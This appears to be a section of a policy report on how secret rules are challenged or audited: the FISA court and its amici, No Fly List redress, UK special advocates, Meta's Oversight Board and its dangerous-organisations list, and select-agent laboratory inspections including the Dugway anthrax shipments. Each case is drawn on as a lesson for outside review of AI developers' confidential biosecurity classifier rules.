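In principle, the older checks should apply to this test. A developer's employee with authorised access could challenge its classification, and a member of the public could request a review. But a requester may have to wait a year before appealing to ISCAP, where about 1,200 other appeals are waiting. By comparison, Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with two newer versions in five months. The panel could also order the NSA to publish the threshold, but it has no authority to change it or rule that it is too low.

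## Can secret rules be challenged in court?

A court, unlike the declassification panel, can strike down a secret rule or order the government to apply it differently. But someone has to argue against the rule first, and the people it affects usually cannot read it. Critics use the term "secret law" for binding interpretations that are hidden from the people they affect. The term covers a secret standard that officials must meet before they spy on anyone. It does not cover the name of a person under surveillance, which is a fact rather than a law, and publishing it would ruin the investigation.

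An AI developer's classifier constitution is company policy and not law, but it creates a similar difficulty for the users it affects.

### The bulk telephone records

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to rule on US government requests for foreign intelligence surveillance. Its eleven judges come from the ordinary federal courts and serve for up to seven years. The advocacy group EPIC explains in *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)* that the court normally hears only government lawyers, and that the target does not learn of the order. A judge who approves an ordinary search warrant also hears only one side, but a defendant can contest the warrant at trial, whereas most targets of foreign intelligence surveillance never face a trial. The surveillance court also approves whole programmes and interprets the statutes that authorise them.

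A section of the Patriot Act let the government demand business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. In May 2006 the government argued to the court that the records of nearly all American telephone calls were relevant, because analysts could find a terrorist's unknown contacts only by searching the whole collection. The court agreed, and telephone companies then had to hand over the numbers, time and length of calls every day, though not what people said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, later found that no judge of the court had written an opinion explaining this interpretation until August 2013.

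The judges did supervise the programme. In 2009 the court learned that the NSA had been checking incoming records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the required standard of suspicion, and it restricted the agency's searches for several months. The court enforced the programme's rules but did not reconsider whether the statute allowed the programme. Some members of Congress also knew how the government had interpreted the Patriot Act. Senator Ron Wyden warned in 2011 that Americans would be angry when they found out, but secrecy rules prevented him from telling them.

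The secret interpretation lasted seven years, until June 2013, when *The Guardian* published one of the orders, leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden. By then 14 judges had approved the programme a total of 34 times. The leak let the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sue, because the order covered its telephone company. A trial judge sided with the government that December, so an opponent in 2006 might well have lost too. But the ACLU could appeal, and in May 2015, less than two years after the leak, a federal appeals court rejected the government's idea of relevance as "unprecedented and unwarranted".

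### Friends of the surveillance court

The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 ended the bulk collection and gave the surveillance court a way to hear from outsiders. The court keeps a list of people eligible to serve as amicus curiae ("friend of the court"), an adviser who is not a party to the case. The Intercept (2015) reported that the court's first appointee was Preston Burton, a defence lawyer known for representing accused spies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* now names ten people, including four technology specialists, one of whom is the chief technology officer of a security company.

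Title 50 of the U.S. Code contains the current rules. The court must appoint an amicus when it thinks a case presents a new or significant interpretation of the law, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate. It may also appoint one in any other case, including for technical advice. An amicus must be eligible for access to classified information and may see the applications, precedents and other material that the court considers relevant, but the government does not have to hand over privileged information.

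A court can quickly give case materials to an outside adviser who has security clearance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review hears appeals from the surveillance court. Its *FISCR Order Appointing Amicus Curiae and Briefing Order* (2016) appointed an amicus on 17 February and told the clerk to provide the case materials by 22 February. The amicus counted as a member of the court's staff for security purposes.

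An amicus who loses cannot appeal. The government can appeal when the court refuses an application, and a company can contest an order addressed to it. If the court approves an application over an amicus's objections, only that court can send the legal question to the Court of Review, so the judges who accepted a broad interpretation also decide whether it is reconsidered.

Under a 2024 law, the court must now normally appoint an amicus when it reviews the yearly Section 702 certifications, which let the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without an individual order for each target. The court then has 60 days to decide, barring extraordinary circumstances. It should, where practicable, choose an amicus with expertise in both civil liberties and intelligence collection. Goitein (2026), who co-wrote the Brennan Center's report on overclassification, told Congress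 that this preference makes the court more likely to choose former government employees.

The 2024 law also restricts every amicus to the issues the court identifies. This may keep cases short, but EPIC objects that a central part of an expert's job is spotting issues the judges have missed. The restriction would be especially awkward for a biology rule, because a judge might ask whether a definition of transmissibility is too vague when a virologist would see that the real fault is in the list of viruses it applies to.

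### Results so far

According to EPIC, the court had appointed amici only 29 times by the end of 2023, and never for an application to watch a particular person. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven appointments in 2024, involving five people. It counts each person separately, even when two work on the same case, so its figure is not directly comparable with EPIC's. In 2024 the court never used its power to declare an appointment inappropriate.

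Most cases therefore still have no outside participant, and the judges depend on the government for the facts. In 2019 the court ordered the FBI to explain how it would make its applications accurate, after an inspector general found serious errors in some of them. The FBI could not produce the file of supporting evidence for four of the 29 applications the inspector general examined. The 2024 law requires the government to disclose information that might undermine its application. It also requires lawyers chosen by the court to review applications that target Americans and point out weaknesses to the judge.

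The judges sometimes change or refuse applications without an amicus. In 2024 they modified or partly refused 79 of 308 proposed applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches, or about 26%. In 2025 they modified or refused 100 of 257, about 39%, based on figures from the Justice Department (2026). According to the same report, the court approved surveillance in all 250 final applications that asked for it. That number, which critics can cite to call the court a rubber stamp, leaves out applications that the government changed or dropped after hearing the judges' concerns. A former chief judge of the court made a similar point in *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies* (Swift, 2026). However, the percentages do not show how much surveillance the judges prevented, because a modification can be as minor as a new reporting requirement.

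The best example of amici changing a result comes from 2018, when the FBI wanted approval for its rules on searching Section 702 data for information about Americans. The amici argued that agents should record which searches concerned Americans and write down the reason before reading what they found. The surveillance court agreed that the FBI's rules were unlawful, and in 2019 the Court of Review upheld the part of the decision about records. The FBI then adopted both requirements. The amici could win this argument without publishing operational secrets because they were contesting a procedure and the judges had to rule on it. The FBI did not always obey the new rules. In 2022 the surveillance court described broad searches, made without suspicion, for protesters and political donors.

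In another case, the court appointed an amicus and then refused in January 2025 to let the government use a new surveillance technique. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced that the technique did not meet the statute's requirements (ODNI, 2025). In the announcement, ODNI did not credit the amicus with the result, and the judge might have refused without one.

A company with its own reasons to challenge secret rules can be at least as effective. In 2022 a service provider persuaded the court that Section 702 did not cover one of its services, and the Court of Review agreed in 2023. Congress responded in 2024 by expanding the kinds of companies the government could compel to help. The challenge forced the government to seek new powers from Congress in public, even though the provider's name and service remained secret.

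### The ruling of March 2026

The 2015 law requires the government to publish significant opinions of the surveillance court, with redactions or as a summary if necessary. On 17 March 2026 the court approved another year of collection under Section 702 but objected to filters that analysts used to search the data. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the filters let analysts reach Americans' communications without the written justifications the law requires. The court reportedly held that narrowing the results to one American's messages counts as a search for that person. The government had 180 days to publish the opinion or a summary, and on 27 October it was 44 days late.

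The public again learned of an important legal interpretation from journalists, when *The New York Times* reported the ruling in April, according to The American Prospect (2026). This time the secret interpretation protects Americans, which suggests that officials may also keep a ruling secret because it embarrasses them. Wyden and another senator accuse the administration of hiding the opinion while asking Congress to restore Section 702, which lapsed in June. The Justice Department has reportedly appealed, but an amicus would have had no right to appeal if the court had approved the filters.

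The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that collection can continue until the court's approval expires in March 2027. The general rules on amici remain in force, but unless Congress restores the section, there will be no yearly reviews for which the court must appoint one.

People outside a case have little power to force publication. The surveillance court rejected the ACLU's argument that the First Amendment gives the public a right to read the court's opinions on bulk collection. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review called that decision thoughtful and careful, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the matter in 2021.

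Ordinary courts give a defendant more, but they are slow. In a criminal case that began in 2011, a federal judge eventually held that the FBI's warrantless search of Section 702 data for information about a defendant had violated the Constitution. The judge still allowed prosecutors to use the evidence, according to the ACLU's *Section 702 Memorandum and Order*.

### How travellers contest the No Fly List

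The No Fly List bars people the US government suspects of being a terrorist threat from flights to, from or within the country. It resembles an AI classifier more closely than surveillance does, because the person affected knows they were refused. For years, though, travellers could not find out why. They could complain to the Department of Homeland Security's redress programme, which replied by letter without confirming or denying that they were on the list.

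This secrecy hid simple mistakes. In 2004 an FBI agent put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, on the list by ticking the wrong boxes on a form. Ibrahim sued in 2006, and the government fought the case for years on national security grounds. A judge established the cause in 2014, after a trial. Officials could have corrected the error by comparing the form with what the agent had meant to write, without changing or publishing the criteria.

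In *Latif v. Holder*, 13 people who had been refused boarding challenged the redress procedure. They sued in 2010 and won in June 2014, when a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the procedure violated their constitutional right to due process. She weighed the travellers' interest in flying, the risk of mistakes and the government's interest in security. She found that the risk of mistakes was high because people who did not know the reasons against them could not correct errors. She ordered the government to provide notice and a chance to respond but let it decide how to protect classified information. That October the government told seven of the 13 that they were not on the No Fly List.

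Since 2015, a US citizen or permanent resident who has been refused boarding can learn whether they are on the list. If they are, they can ask which criterion they meet and receive an unclassified summary of the reasons, as far as the government thinks security allows. They can reply in writing before the head of the Transportation Security Administration makes a final decision, which a federal appeals court can review. Some people receive only the criterion, and the government can show the judges classified evidence that the traveller never sees. An appeals court upheld this procedure in 2019, nine years into the same litigation.

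*FBI v. Fikre* (2024) dealt with the government's habit of ending such cases by giving way, as it did in the export-control cases. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said that FBI agents had offered to take him off the list if he became an informant. He sued in 2013. The government removed him in 2016, declared that it would not relist him based on the information it then had, and asked the courts to dismiss the case. The Supreme Court unanimously refused, because the declaration did not rule out relisting him for doing the same things again. The decision makes it harder for officials to avoid a ruling, but it came 11 years after he sued and did not settle whether they had been right to list him.

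### Special advocates in the United Kingdom

Britain gives the affected person a representative who can read the secret evidence. Parliament created special advocates in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights criticised how the government used secret evidence in deportation cases, and extended the system to civil cases in general in 2013. A special advocate is a security-cleared barrister who attends the closed part of a hearing, argues for disclosing more of the evidence and questions the government's witnesses. The advocate argues for a particular person, unlike an American amicus, who advises the court.

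A special advocate and the person they represent can talk freely only until the advocate reads the closed material. After that, the advocate needs the court's permission to ask the person anything about the case, and the government can object. Suppose a closed document places the person at a meeting on a certain day. The person may have been in hospital, but the advocate cannot ask without permission. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that people under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, must learn enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. Special advocates have also complained that they have no practical way to call their own expert witnesses.

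The ban on communication might do less damage in a dispute about an AI safeguard, because a blocked virologist knows what they asked and why it mattered, and could explain both to the advocate before the advocate read the classifier constitution. The ban would still cause a problem if the constitution treated a common laboratory method as a warning sign. The advocate would want to ask the virologist how many laboratories use the method, but that question could reveal the rule. An independent virologist with the same access as the advocate could answer it instead.

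### Applying this to an AI developer's rules

A cleared opponent would need to understand both pathogens and classifiers to contest biology criteria as the amici contested the FBI's rules in 2018, and lawyers would need scientists working with them. The surveillance court's technology specialists are a precedent for this, although the court decides when to consult them.

The opponent would also need someone who is obliged to respond to objections. The FBI changed its search rules because judges had ruled against it. Anthropic has not described a comparable duty to respond to the experts it consulted.

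Finally, a challenge requires a dispute. The No Fly cases began with a refusal at an airport, and a blocked request could similarly start a dispute over a classifier. Filtering training data produces no such event, so a developer could instead let the opponent choose which of the filter's rules to challenge. Congress took that freedom away from amici in 2024.

Even a fast court might be too slow to rule on secret rules before they change. If a case about Fable 5's biology rules had opened on the day of its release and taken 60 days, the time the surveillance court has for its yearly reviews, the ruling would have come one day after Anthropic announced its new rules. An opponent could save time by reviewing the replacement rules before they take effect.

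In the United States, a researcher blocked by a private company may have no legal case. The constitutional right to due process that decided *Latif* restricts the government, and a company can generally choose what its product will do. A contract could give a customer some rights, but OpenAI's trusted access terms leave suspension to the company's sole discretion. A researcher might argue that the government was behind a rule, since Anthropic trained one of its cybersecurity classifiers with government help, but that would be hard to prove. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by people who said that officials had pressed social media companies to remove their posts, because the plaintiffs could not adequately link the removals to that pressure. A researcher who cannot read a developer's criteria would have even more trouble showing who wrote them.

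## What happened when outsiders reviewed Meta's secret list of dangerous organisations?

Courts offer little help against a private company's secret rules, but a company can agree to outside review, as Meta did when it set up the Oversight Board. The Board hears appeals from Facebook and Instagram users whose posts Meta has removed. Some appeals concern a secret list of people and organisations that Meta considers dangerous. The Board's work has exposed a serious error in how Meta applied its rules about the list, and Meta has changed some of those rules on the Board's advice. The Board has also been asking Meta since January 2021 to publish the list, or at least examples from it, but Meta has declined.

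### What the list does

Meta, called Facebook until October 2021, has kept secret lists of dangerous people and groups since at least 2018, according to Just Security. Its Dangerous Individuals and Organizations policy bars anyone on the list from having an account and limits what everyone else may write about them. Under the rules Meta introduced in June 2021, those limits depended on which of three tiers the listed person or group was in.

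- Tier 1 covered terrorist, hate and criminal groups. Users could not praise or support them, even for non-violent activities.
- Tier 2 covered armed rebels and similar groups that mostly attack governments. Users could praise their non-violent actions but could not express "substantive support" for the groups.
- Tier 3 covered groups that repeatedly used hate speech or seemed likely to become violent, including many American militias. Users could discuss them freely.

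Users whose posts broke these rules received a "severe strike", which leads to suspension sooner than an ordinary strike. In December 2023 Meta replaced the ban on praise with bans on glorification and on "unclear references", such as a photograph of a listed person posted without comment. A month later Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals (DOI) Policy Update* announced two tiers instead of three.

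Users can read the policy and work out some of the names, because Meta's list includes everyone on three public US government lists of terrorists and drug traffickers. They cannot see the names Meta added itself or the full instructions to moderators, so a user may know that Meta forbids praise of listed organisations without knowing whether a particular organisation is listed.

Meta worries that publishing the list would help banned groups get round the rules and would endanger its employees. It gave both reasons in *Case on a Nazi quote*, its response to one of the Board's first decisions. It also fears lawsuits, and CasaPound, a far-right Italian movement, has already taken it to court in Rome.

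### The leak of October 2021

The Intercept's *Revealed* made the list public on 12 October 2021, with minor redactions. The list had more than 4,000 entries. Alleged terrorists made up about 70% of Tier 1, and nearly 1,000 entries came from a US Treasury sanctions list. Tier 1 also included close to 500 hate groups, more than half of them white supremacist.

Other entries were harder to connect with any danger. They included more than 200 musical acts, a dead 14-year-old soldier, an Iranian tractor manufacturer and a medical university that was developing a Covid-19 vaccine. Governments use sanctions to punish foreign adversaries, so when Meta copied a sanctions list, it also banned companies that threatened nobody on Facebook.

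Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center told The Intercept that the harshest penalties fell on heavily Muslim regions and communities. Only a few dozen of the more than a thousand listed terrorist groups were based in North America or Western Europe, while hundreds of mostly white American militias were in the lenient Tier 3. Meta replied that it sorted groups by their behaviour and banned far more white supremacist groups than any government did. Fox Business' *Leaked Facebook document reveals blacklist of dangerous organizations, individuals* reported that Brian Fishman, who directed the policy, called the claim of bias "misleading" and "inaccurate".

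Much of the imbalance came from the sanctions list, so the totals do not show that Meta's own staff judged similar groups differently. The treatment of militias is better evidence for the critics, because Meta created that category itself. The digital rights group EFF separately argued that people in some countries need to discuss listed groups that play major roles in their government. In one case, Meta removed an Urdu-language newspaper's post about a Taliban plan to resume education for women and girls, and the Board later overturned the removal.

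The leak also let users compare their complaints with the rules. Global Voices' *Facebook’s ‘Dangerous Individuals and Organizations’ list concerns Oromo users in Ethiopia* (2021) reported that Oromo users said they could not even mention the Oromo Liberation Army on Facebook. The leaked list put the group in Tier 2 as a violent non-state actor. Users were allowed to mention Tier 2 groups and even praise their peaceful activities. If the Oromo users were right, Meta was enforcing a stricter rule than the one it had written. Before the leak, outsiders could not have known whether the rule banned such mentions or Meta was misapplying it.

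There is little sign that publication caused the harm Meta had predicted. The company gave The Intercept no information about a specific threat to its staff. When it explained its secrecy to the Board for an opinion published in 2024, more than two years after the leak, it again described risks to employees and enforcement. The Board's summary mentions lawsuits, but no attack on an employee and no group that used the leaked list to evade the rules. An example of either would have strengthened Meta's case, but its absence is weak evidence, because Meta might keep such incidents private and the leaked copy became less useful as the company added names.

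### What the Oversight Board can order

A user who has lost an appeal within Meta can take the case to the Board. Researchers blocked by an AI developer have no outside body to appeal to. If the Board overturns the removal of a post, Meta must restore it. The Board can also recommend policy changes, and Meta can ask it for an advisory opinion on a general question. Meta must respond to this advice within 60 days but does not have to follow it. The Board can therefore make Meta restore a post about a listed person, but it can only advise Meta to take that person off the list.

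In a 2021 report, the Oversight Board found that Meta's policy on dangerous organisations accounted for nearly a third of the cases reaching the Board in which Meta admitted that its original decision was wrong.

### The lost exception for Abdullah Öcalan

In January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that the United States, the European Union and Turkey classify as terrorist. Turkey has held Öcalan in an island prison since 1999. The user called for a conversation about ending Öcalan's solitary confinement and did not mention the PKK or endorse violence. An automated system flagged the post, a moderator removed it as support for a dangerous person, and a second moderator agreed.

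While preparing to explain the removal to the Oversight Board, Meta found an internal rule from 2017 that allowed users to discuss the prison conditions of listed people. It had written the rule partly because of international concern about Öcalan himself. In 2018 Meta switched its moderators to a new review system and failed to transfer the rule. A copy remained in a training annex, but moderators had difficulty finding it. According to the Board's 2021 decision on the case, *Öcalan's isolation*, Meta learned of the mistake only because this user appealed.

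Meta restored the post on 23 April, 70 days after removing it, and admitted its mistake in Facebook's *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding the Support of Abdullah Ӧcalan* (2021). But more than two months later, it still had not put the missing rule back into its guidance for moderators.

The Board concluded that secrecy was one reason the mistake lasted about three years. If Meta had published the exception, users could have pointed out that moderators were ignoring it. Publishing it would also have carried little risk, since permission to discuss a prisoner's treatment does not help anyone plan an attack.

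Restoring the rule might not correct the automated system, because a classifier trained on the moderators' decisions could have learned to remove the same harmless posts. The Board therefore recommended that Meta check its classifiers and, where necessary, exclude the mistaken decisions from their training data. An AI developer that found an exception missing from its classifier constitution would have to correct the training examples as well as the constitution.

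One appeal revealed that Meta had lost a rule, an error that probably affected many users, but the Board could not find out how many other posts Meta had removed as a result. Meta said that counting them was not technically feasible. The Board also asked how often Meta made mistakes when it enforced its bans on praise and support. Meta did not measure errors for individual rules. It did have separate error rates for moderators and automated systems, but it refused to share them because it did not think the Board needed them to decide the case.

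### The word "shaheed"

The Board's 2024 advisory opinion concerned a rule that Meta knew was causing mistakes. People often translate the Arabic word "shaheed" as "martyr", but speakers of Arabic and several other languages also use it for victims of accidents, wars and terrorist attacks, and as a personal name. Meta removed every post that applied the word to a listed person, even in a news report. The company thought the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. Even a complaint about the state of a road could break the rule if the road's name included a listed person's name and the title "shaheed".

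Meta began to reconsider the ban in 2020, but its staff could not agree on a replacement. It asked the Oversight Board for advice in a request dated 8 February 2023 (Meta (2023)). In *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, a majority of the Board recommended that Meta stop treating the word as a violation in itself. Meta would remove a post containing the word only if the post broke another rule or included one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention to use or carry one, or a reference to an attack that Meta had listed. Even then, news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation would be exempt.

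Meta had proposed six signals, so it tested the Board's list of three on real posts from countries where people often use the word "shaheed". Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*, updated in July 2024, reports that in initial results the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech disproportionately. Meta then accepted the Board's recommendation in full. An AI developer could test an outside reviewer's proposal the same way, by running the old and new rules on a sample of real requests.

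There was little evidence about harm. Researchers working for the Board examined more than 12,000 public posts that used the word "shaheed" after the Hamas attacks of October 2023 and found only two that supported Hamas. But they could study only posts that Meta had left online, so the sample omitted those most likely to break the rules. A minority of the Board's members preferred to keep the ban or adopt a more cautious alternative. Some argued that terrorist groups use the word to glorify killers, and others that nobody had adequate data on the harm or the mistaken removals. CyberWell, which monitors antisemitism online, warned in *Shaheed* (2024) that the change could cause real-world harm.

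The Board was only one of the reasons Meta loosened its policy. In August 2023, while the Board was still working on its opinion, Meta expanded the exceptions for social and political discussion. Internal documents obtained by The Intercept (2023) show that the company had acknowledged removing more speech than it intended.

### How much of the list the Board saw

For the "shaheed" opinion, Meta gave the Board its Tier 1 list and explained how it chose the names. It withheld Tiers 2 and 3 because it banned praise only of those in Tier 1. That was a reasonable explanation for a review of one word, but it let Meta decide which parts of the list were relevant. By then, The Intercept had published the 2021 versions of both tiers.

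The Oversight Board studied the Tier 1 list in depth, but its published opinion does not assess whether particular people or groups belong there. According to the opinion, Meta added fewer than 1,000 entries in 2022 and used its removal procedure fewer than 10 times. These upper limits do not show how fast the list was growing, but if staff rarely remove entries, the list will probably include groups that are no longer dangerous.

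The Board asked for regular audits, and Meta agreed. Under Meta's new criteria, a group can leave the list only if it is no longer involved in violence or hate, is not a symbol of either, and is not on any of the three US government lists. The last condition means that an audit cannot remove a group listed by mistake while the US government also lists it by mistake.

### The request to publish the list

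In January 2021, the Oversight Board first recommended that Meta publish the list "or, at the very least, a list of examples". The recommendation was part of a decision that overturned the removal of a post with a quotation wrongly attributed to the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels. Meta replied that it needed more time to assess the risks. That June it published definitions of praise, support and representation, as the Board had also recommended, but it kept the names secret. The Board repeated its request in the Öcalan decision. According to a later Oversight Board tracker, Meta declined after a feasibility assessment.

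In 2024 the Board made a much smaller request, for the number of entries in each tier and the number added and removed each year. Meta refused, saying that people could misinterpret the figures without an account of the process and the full list, which Meta was withholding.

Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a status table updated in June 2026, nevertheless marks this recommendation as complete. Meta had promised only a fuller description of its listing procedure, and it counts partial implementation as completion, so a tally of completed recommendations would overstate the Board's influence. The table also marks the new internal guidance on "shaheed" as complete, but it marks the change to the public rules as still in progress, almost two years after Meta accepted that change.

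The Board has since turned to a related list of symbols that Meta associates with dangerous groups. In August 2025, Meta agreed to publish its definition of "references" to such groups. The June 2026 table lists Meta as still considering whether to audit the symbols list and explain how it compiles and enforces the list. Meta was also considering a proposal to relax the rules during armed conflicts, when civilians may need safety information from a listed group.

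### The Board as a model for biology rules

The Board does best on the tests of competence and public reporting. For its "shaheed" opinion, it consulted linguists, counterterrorism experts and people from the affected regions, and it published the minority's objections alongside its own reasoning. Its access to information has been incomplete, as Meta fully answered 130 of the Board's 156 questions in its early cases and declined to answer 14. The evidence on independence is mixed. The Intercept describes the Board as hand-picked by Meta, but the Board has repeatedly ruled against the company. The Board has power over individual posts but can only advise Meta on the list.

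This kind of review is also slow for AI, which changes every few months. The Oversight Board published its "shaheed" opinion more than 13 months after Meta requested it, partly because the Board paused publication after the October 2023 attacks.

Meta can safely give outsiders the final word on a post because it can usually remove the post again if new evidence shows it is dangerous. An AI developer cannot take back an answer that helps someone make a weapon, so it has more reason to resist binding decisions on individual requests. An outside body could instead have the power to make the developer correct a misapplied rule, which would have been enough to resolve the Öcalan case.

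The names on Meta's list are also less dangerous to publish than detailed biology criteria. Knowing that Meta has listed an organisation does not give anyone a new weapon, and an organisation that has lost its accounts may already suspect that it is listed. The Board's argument for publishing the whole list therefore does not apply to a classifier's test examples, which are themselves a guide to hazardous work.

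The argument for publishing exceptions also applies to some cases in biology. If a developer announced that its classifier should allow questions about interpreting routine blood tests, users could report when it blocked such questions. An exception for vaccine research would be riskier to publish in detail, because an attacker could copy its wording to disguise a dangerous request.

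## Can government inspectors audit confidential biosecurity plans?

Government inspectors can visit American pathogen laboratories without notice, read their confidential security plans and stop work if they find a serious danger. They have more power than Meta's Oversight Board, which had to ask the company for information and could not make it answer when it declined some questions. Yet an Army laboratory subject to these government inspections sent live anthrax to other laboratories for more than a decade, partly because its method of killing the bacteria did not work.

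### A public list and confidential plans

Congress laid the basis for the Federal Select Agent Program in 1996, after someone in the United States unlawfully obtained plague bacteria by mail order. At first the programme covered only transfers of dangerous pathogens between laboratories. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress extended it to anyone who possesses or uses them. Two agencies run it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) covers threats to people, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, covers threats to animals and crops.

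The list of regulated pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, is public, and the agencies must review it every two years. It includes the Ebola virus, ricin and the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease. A laboratory that wants to keep any of them must register, appoint an official responsible for compliance, and write a biosafety plan and a security plan. The security plan sets out how the laboratory will prevent theft, loss, release and unauthorised access. The regulations state these aims but leave many details to the laboratory.

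Security plans stay confidential because they would help a thief. Federal law protects them from freedom of information requests, and the programme does not disclose where registered laboratories are or which agents each one holds.

### How an inspection works

Inspectors visit a laboratory before it first registers, before it renews its registration (normally every three years), and at least once in between. They aim to inspect laboratories at the highest safety level every year. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), an audit of the programme, reports that one or two inspectors can finish a simple laboratory in a day, while as many as ten may spend a couple of weeks at a complex one. Many inspectors have doctorates in microbiology or veterinary medicine.

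The inspectors use checklists based on the regulations, a standard biosafety manual and federal research guidelines. They read the security and biosafety plans, check the inventory and training records, walk through the laboratory and interview staff. For example, an inspector could read in the plan that a freezer room must stay locked, try the door, and then ask a technician which people have access.

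After an inspection, the inspectors grade each violation by severity and aim to send the laboratory a report within 30 business days. If they find an immediate threat, they issue an urgent finding within 10 business days. The laboratory must then upload proof that it has corrected the problems. A laboratory with serious or repeated violations can agree to a corrective action plan, which the programme monitors. If it declines, it must correct the violations within 30 days or risk losing its registration.

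Under its *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, the Federal Select Agent Program can suspend a laboratory whose violation poses an imminent danger. The laboratory must then stop work but may keep its pathogens in secure storage. The programme refers every suspension to outside investigators, who can fine a laboratory up to $500,000 per violation. It also reports possible crimes to the FBI.

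The programme rarely uses its strongest powers. Its latest annual report counts 230 registered organisations at the end of 2024, some with several laboratories (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025). The programme carried out 196 inspections that year. It did not suspend or revoke any registrations, and it referred one organisation to investigators for faults in its inventory and records. A companion report lists 10 urgent findings at four organisations (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025). In 2025 there were two urgent findings, but the programme also issued fewer inspection reports (164, down from 197) (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026).

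The programme cites the small number of violations as evidence that most laboratories comply. That is plausible, but inspectors can count only the problems they find. According to the annual report, laboratories gave medical monitoring or treatment to 945 people in 2024 after possible exposure to a select agent, and none fell ill. Only 69 of them were at registered organisations, which the programme inspects. The rest were at places such as diagnostic laboratories, which may discover that they are handling a select agent only when they test a patient's sample.

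### Checks on individual scientists

The FBI checks everyone who applies to work with select agents. It searches electronic records for a fixed set of legal disqualifications, including a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use and being in the United States illegally. An approval lasts three years, and 8,902 people held one at the end of 2024.

The FBI identified 18 people as disqualified that year. Four appealed, and none succeeded. The grounds for disqualification are public and mostly matters of record, so an applicant can tell what to contest, unlike travellers on the No Fly List, who for years could not. The failed appeals may mean only that the records were right, and four cases are too few to show whether the review would catch a mistake.

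The check cannot detect a scientist with a clean record and bad intentions. But it has one advantage over OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind, because a scientist can use a single approval at several institutions.

### Live anthrax from Dugway

On 22 May 2015 a commercial laboratory in Maryland reported live anthrax in vials that should have contained only dead spores. The vials came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) puts the total at 575 live shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015. Nobody fell ill, but 31 workers took antibiotics as a precaution, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax* (2016).

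Dugway tried to kill its anthrax spores with radiation and then tested the batch for survivors, but both steps failed. The Lincoln Daily News reported that Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work attributed this partly to the size of the batches and partly to the short time between radiation and testing. Anthrax spores can sometimes repair themselves, so a batch that seems dead soon after treatment may recover later. Work said that scientists in general lacked the technical information to design a reliable method. Four military laboratories had therefore each written their own, and no two were the same.

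The Pentagon's review, quoted by Inside Defense, found that staff "appear to have followed their own protocols correctly". An inspector checking their work against the written protocol would have found nothing wrong. The programme told the GAO that it did not validate laboratory procedures, because that was the laboratories' responsibility. Since dead spores do not count as a select agent, Dugway's own faulty test determined which vials could leave the programme's control.

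Inspectors had noticed other problems at Dugway. Federal News Network (2015) reported that federal regulators had sent the site at least two violation notices since 2007, with little apparent effect. A later Army investigation blamed complacent leaders who had failed to act after serious incidents between 2007 and 2011, according to Army Times' *Egregious safety failures at Army lab led to anthrax mistakes* (2016). The Army could not establish a single cause. Stricter enforcement might have made Dugway's staff more careful, but they could still have shipped live spores by following the same protocol.

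The programme could judge the method once it had a reason to examine it. Its investigators reached Dugway four days after the discovery. They determined that the procedures failed to kill the spores, according to Sosin (2015), who testified to Congress for the CDC. Inspectors had not effectively checked whether the procedures worked in the previous 11 years.

Other laboratories had made similar mistakes. The programme knew of 10 cases from 2003 to 2015 in which a laboratory had failed to kill a pathogen completely, and the auditors found 11 more, according to Stars and Stripes' *GAO*. Laboratories did not have to report such failures as a separate category, so GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) concluded that the true number was unknown.

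### The 2017 audit

The GAO's 2017 audit criticised the programme's independence. The CDC and APHIS own some of the laboratories that the programme regulates. In 2015 the agencies agreed that the CDC would lead inspections of all Agriculture Department laboratories, but APHIS then led at least three of those inspections itself. Its officials said they had overlooked the agreement. From 2003 to 2016 the programme suspended or revoked 10 registrations, only one of which belonged to a federal laboratory. No federal laboratory had paid a fine. The health department's inspector general saw no point in fining one, since the money would only move within the government.

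The auditors also doubted that inspections focused on the greatest risks. Inspectors spent much of their time counting vials, and some checked that a "Rob" in one record matched a "Robert" in another. Experts told the GAO that the counts did little to prevent theft, because a thief could take a tiny sample from a vial and grow more of the pathogen without changing the count. Laboratories had reported no thefts since 2003, and the recent accidents had all involved safety. The security rules may have prevented thefts, but the vial counts are unlikely to be the reason if a thief could evade them so easily.

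APHIS officials replied that Congress had created the programme to improve security. They also acknowledged that inspectors can check a lock much more easily than they can judge whether staff carry out a procedure safely.

The programme was also short of expertise. APHIS had assigned a security specialist to inspect ventilation systems, which keep pathogens from escaping. Some inspection reports took more than 200 business days to arrive.

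Britain's Health and Safety Executive inspects pathogen laboratories and owns none of those it oversees. A separate office handles security for the most dangerous pathogens, so safety inspectors do not have to divide their time between safety and security.

### What changed afterwards

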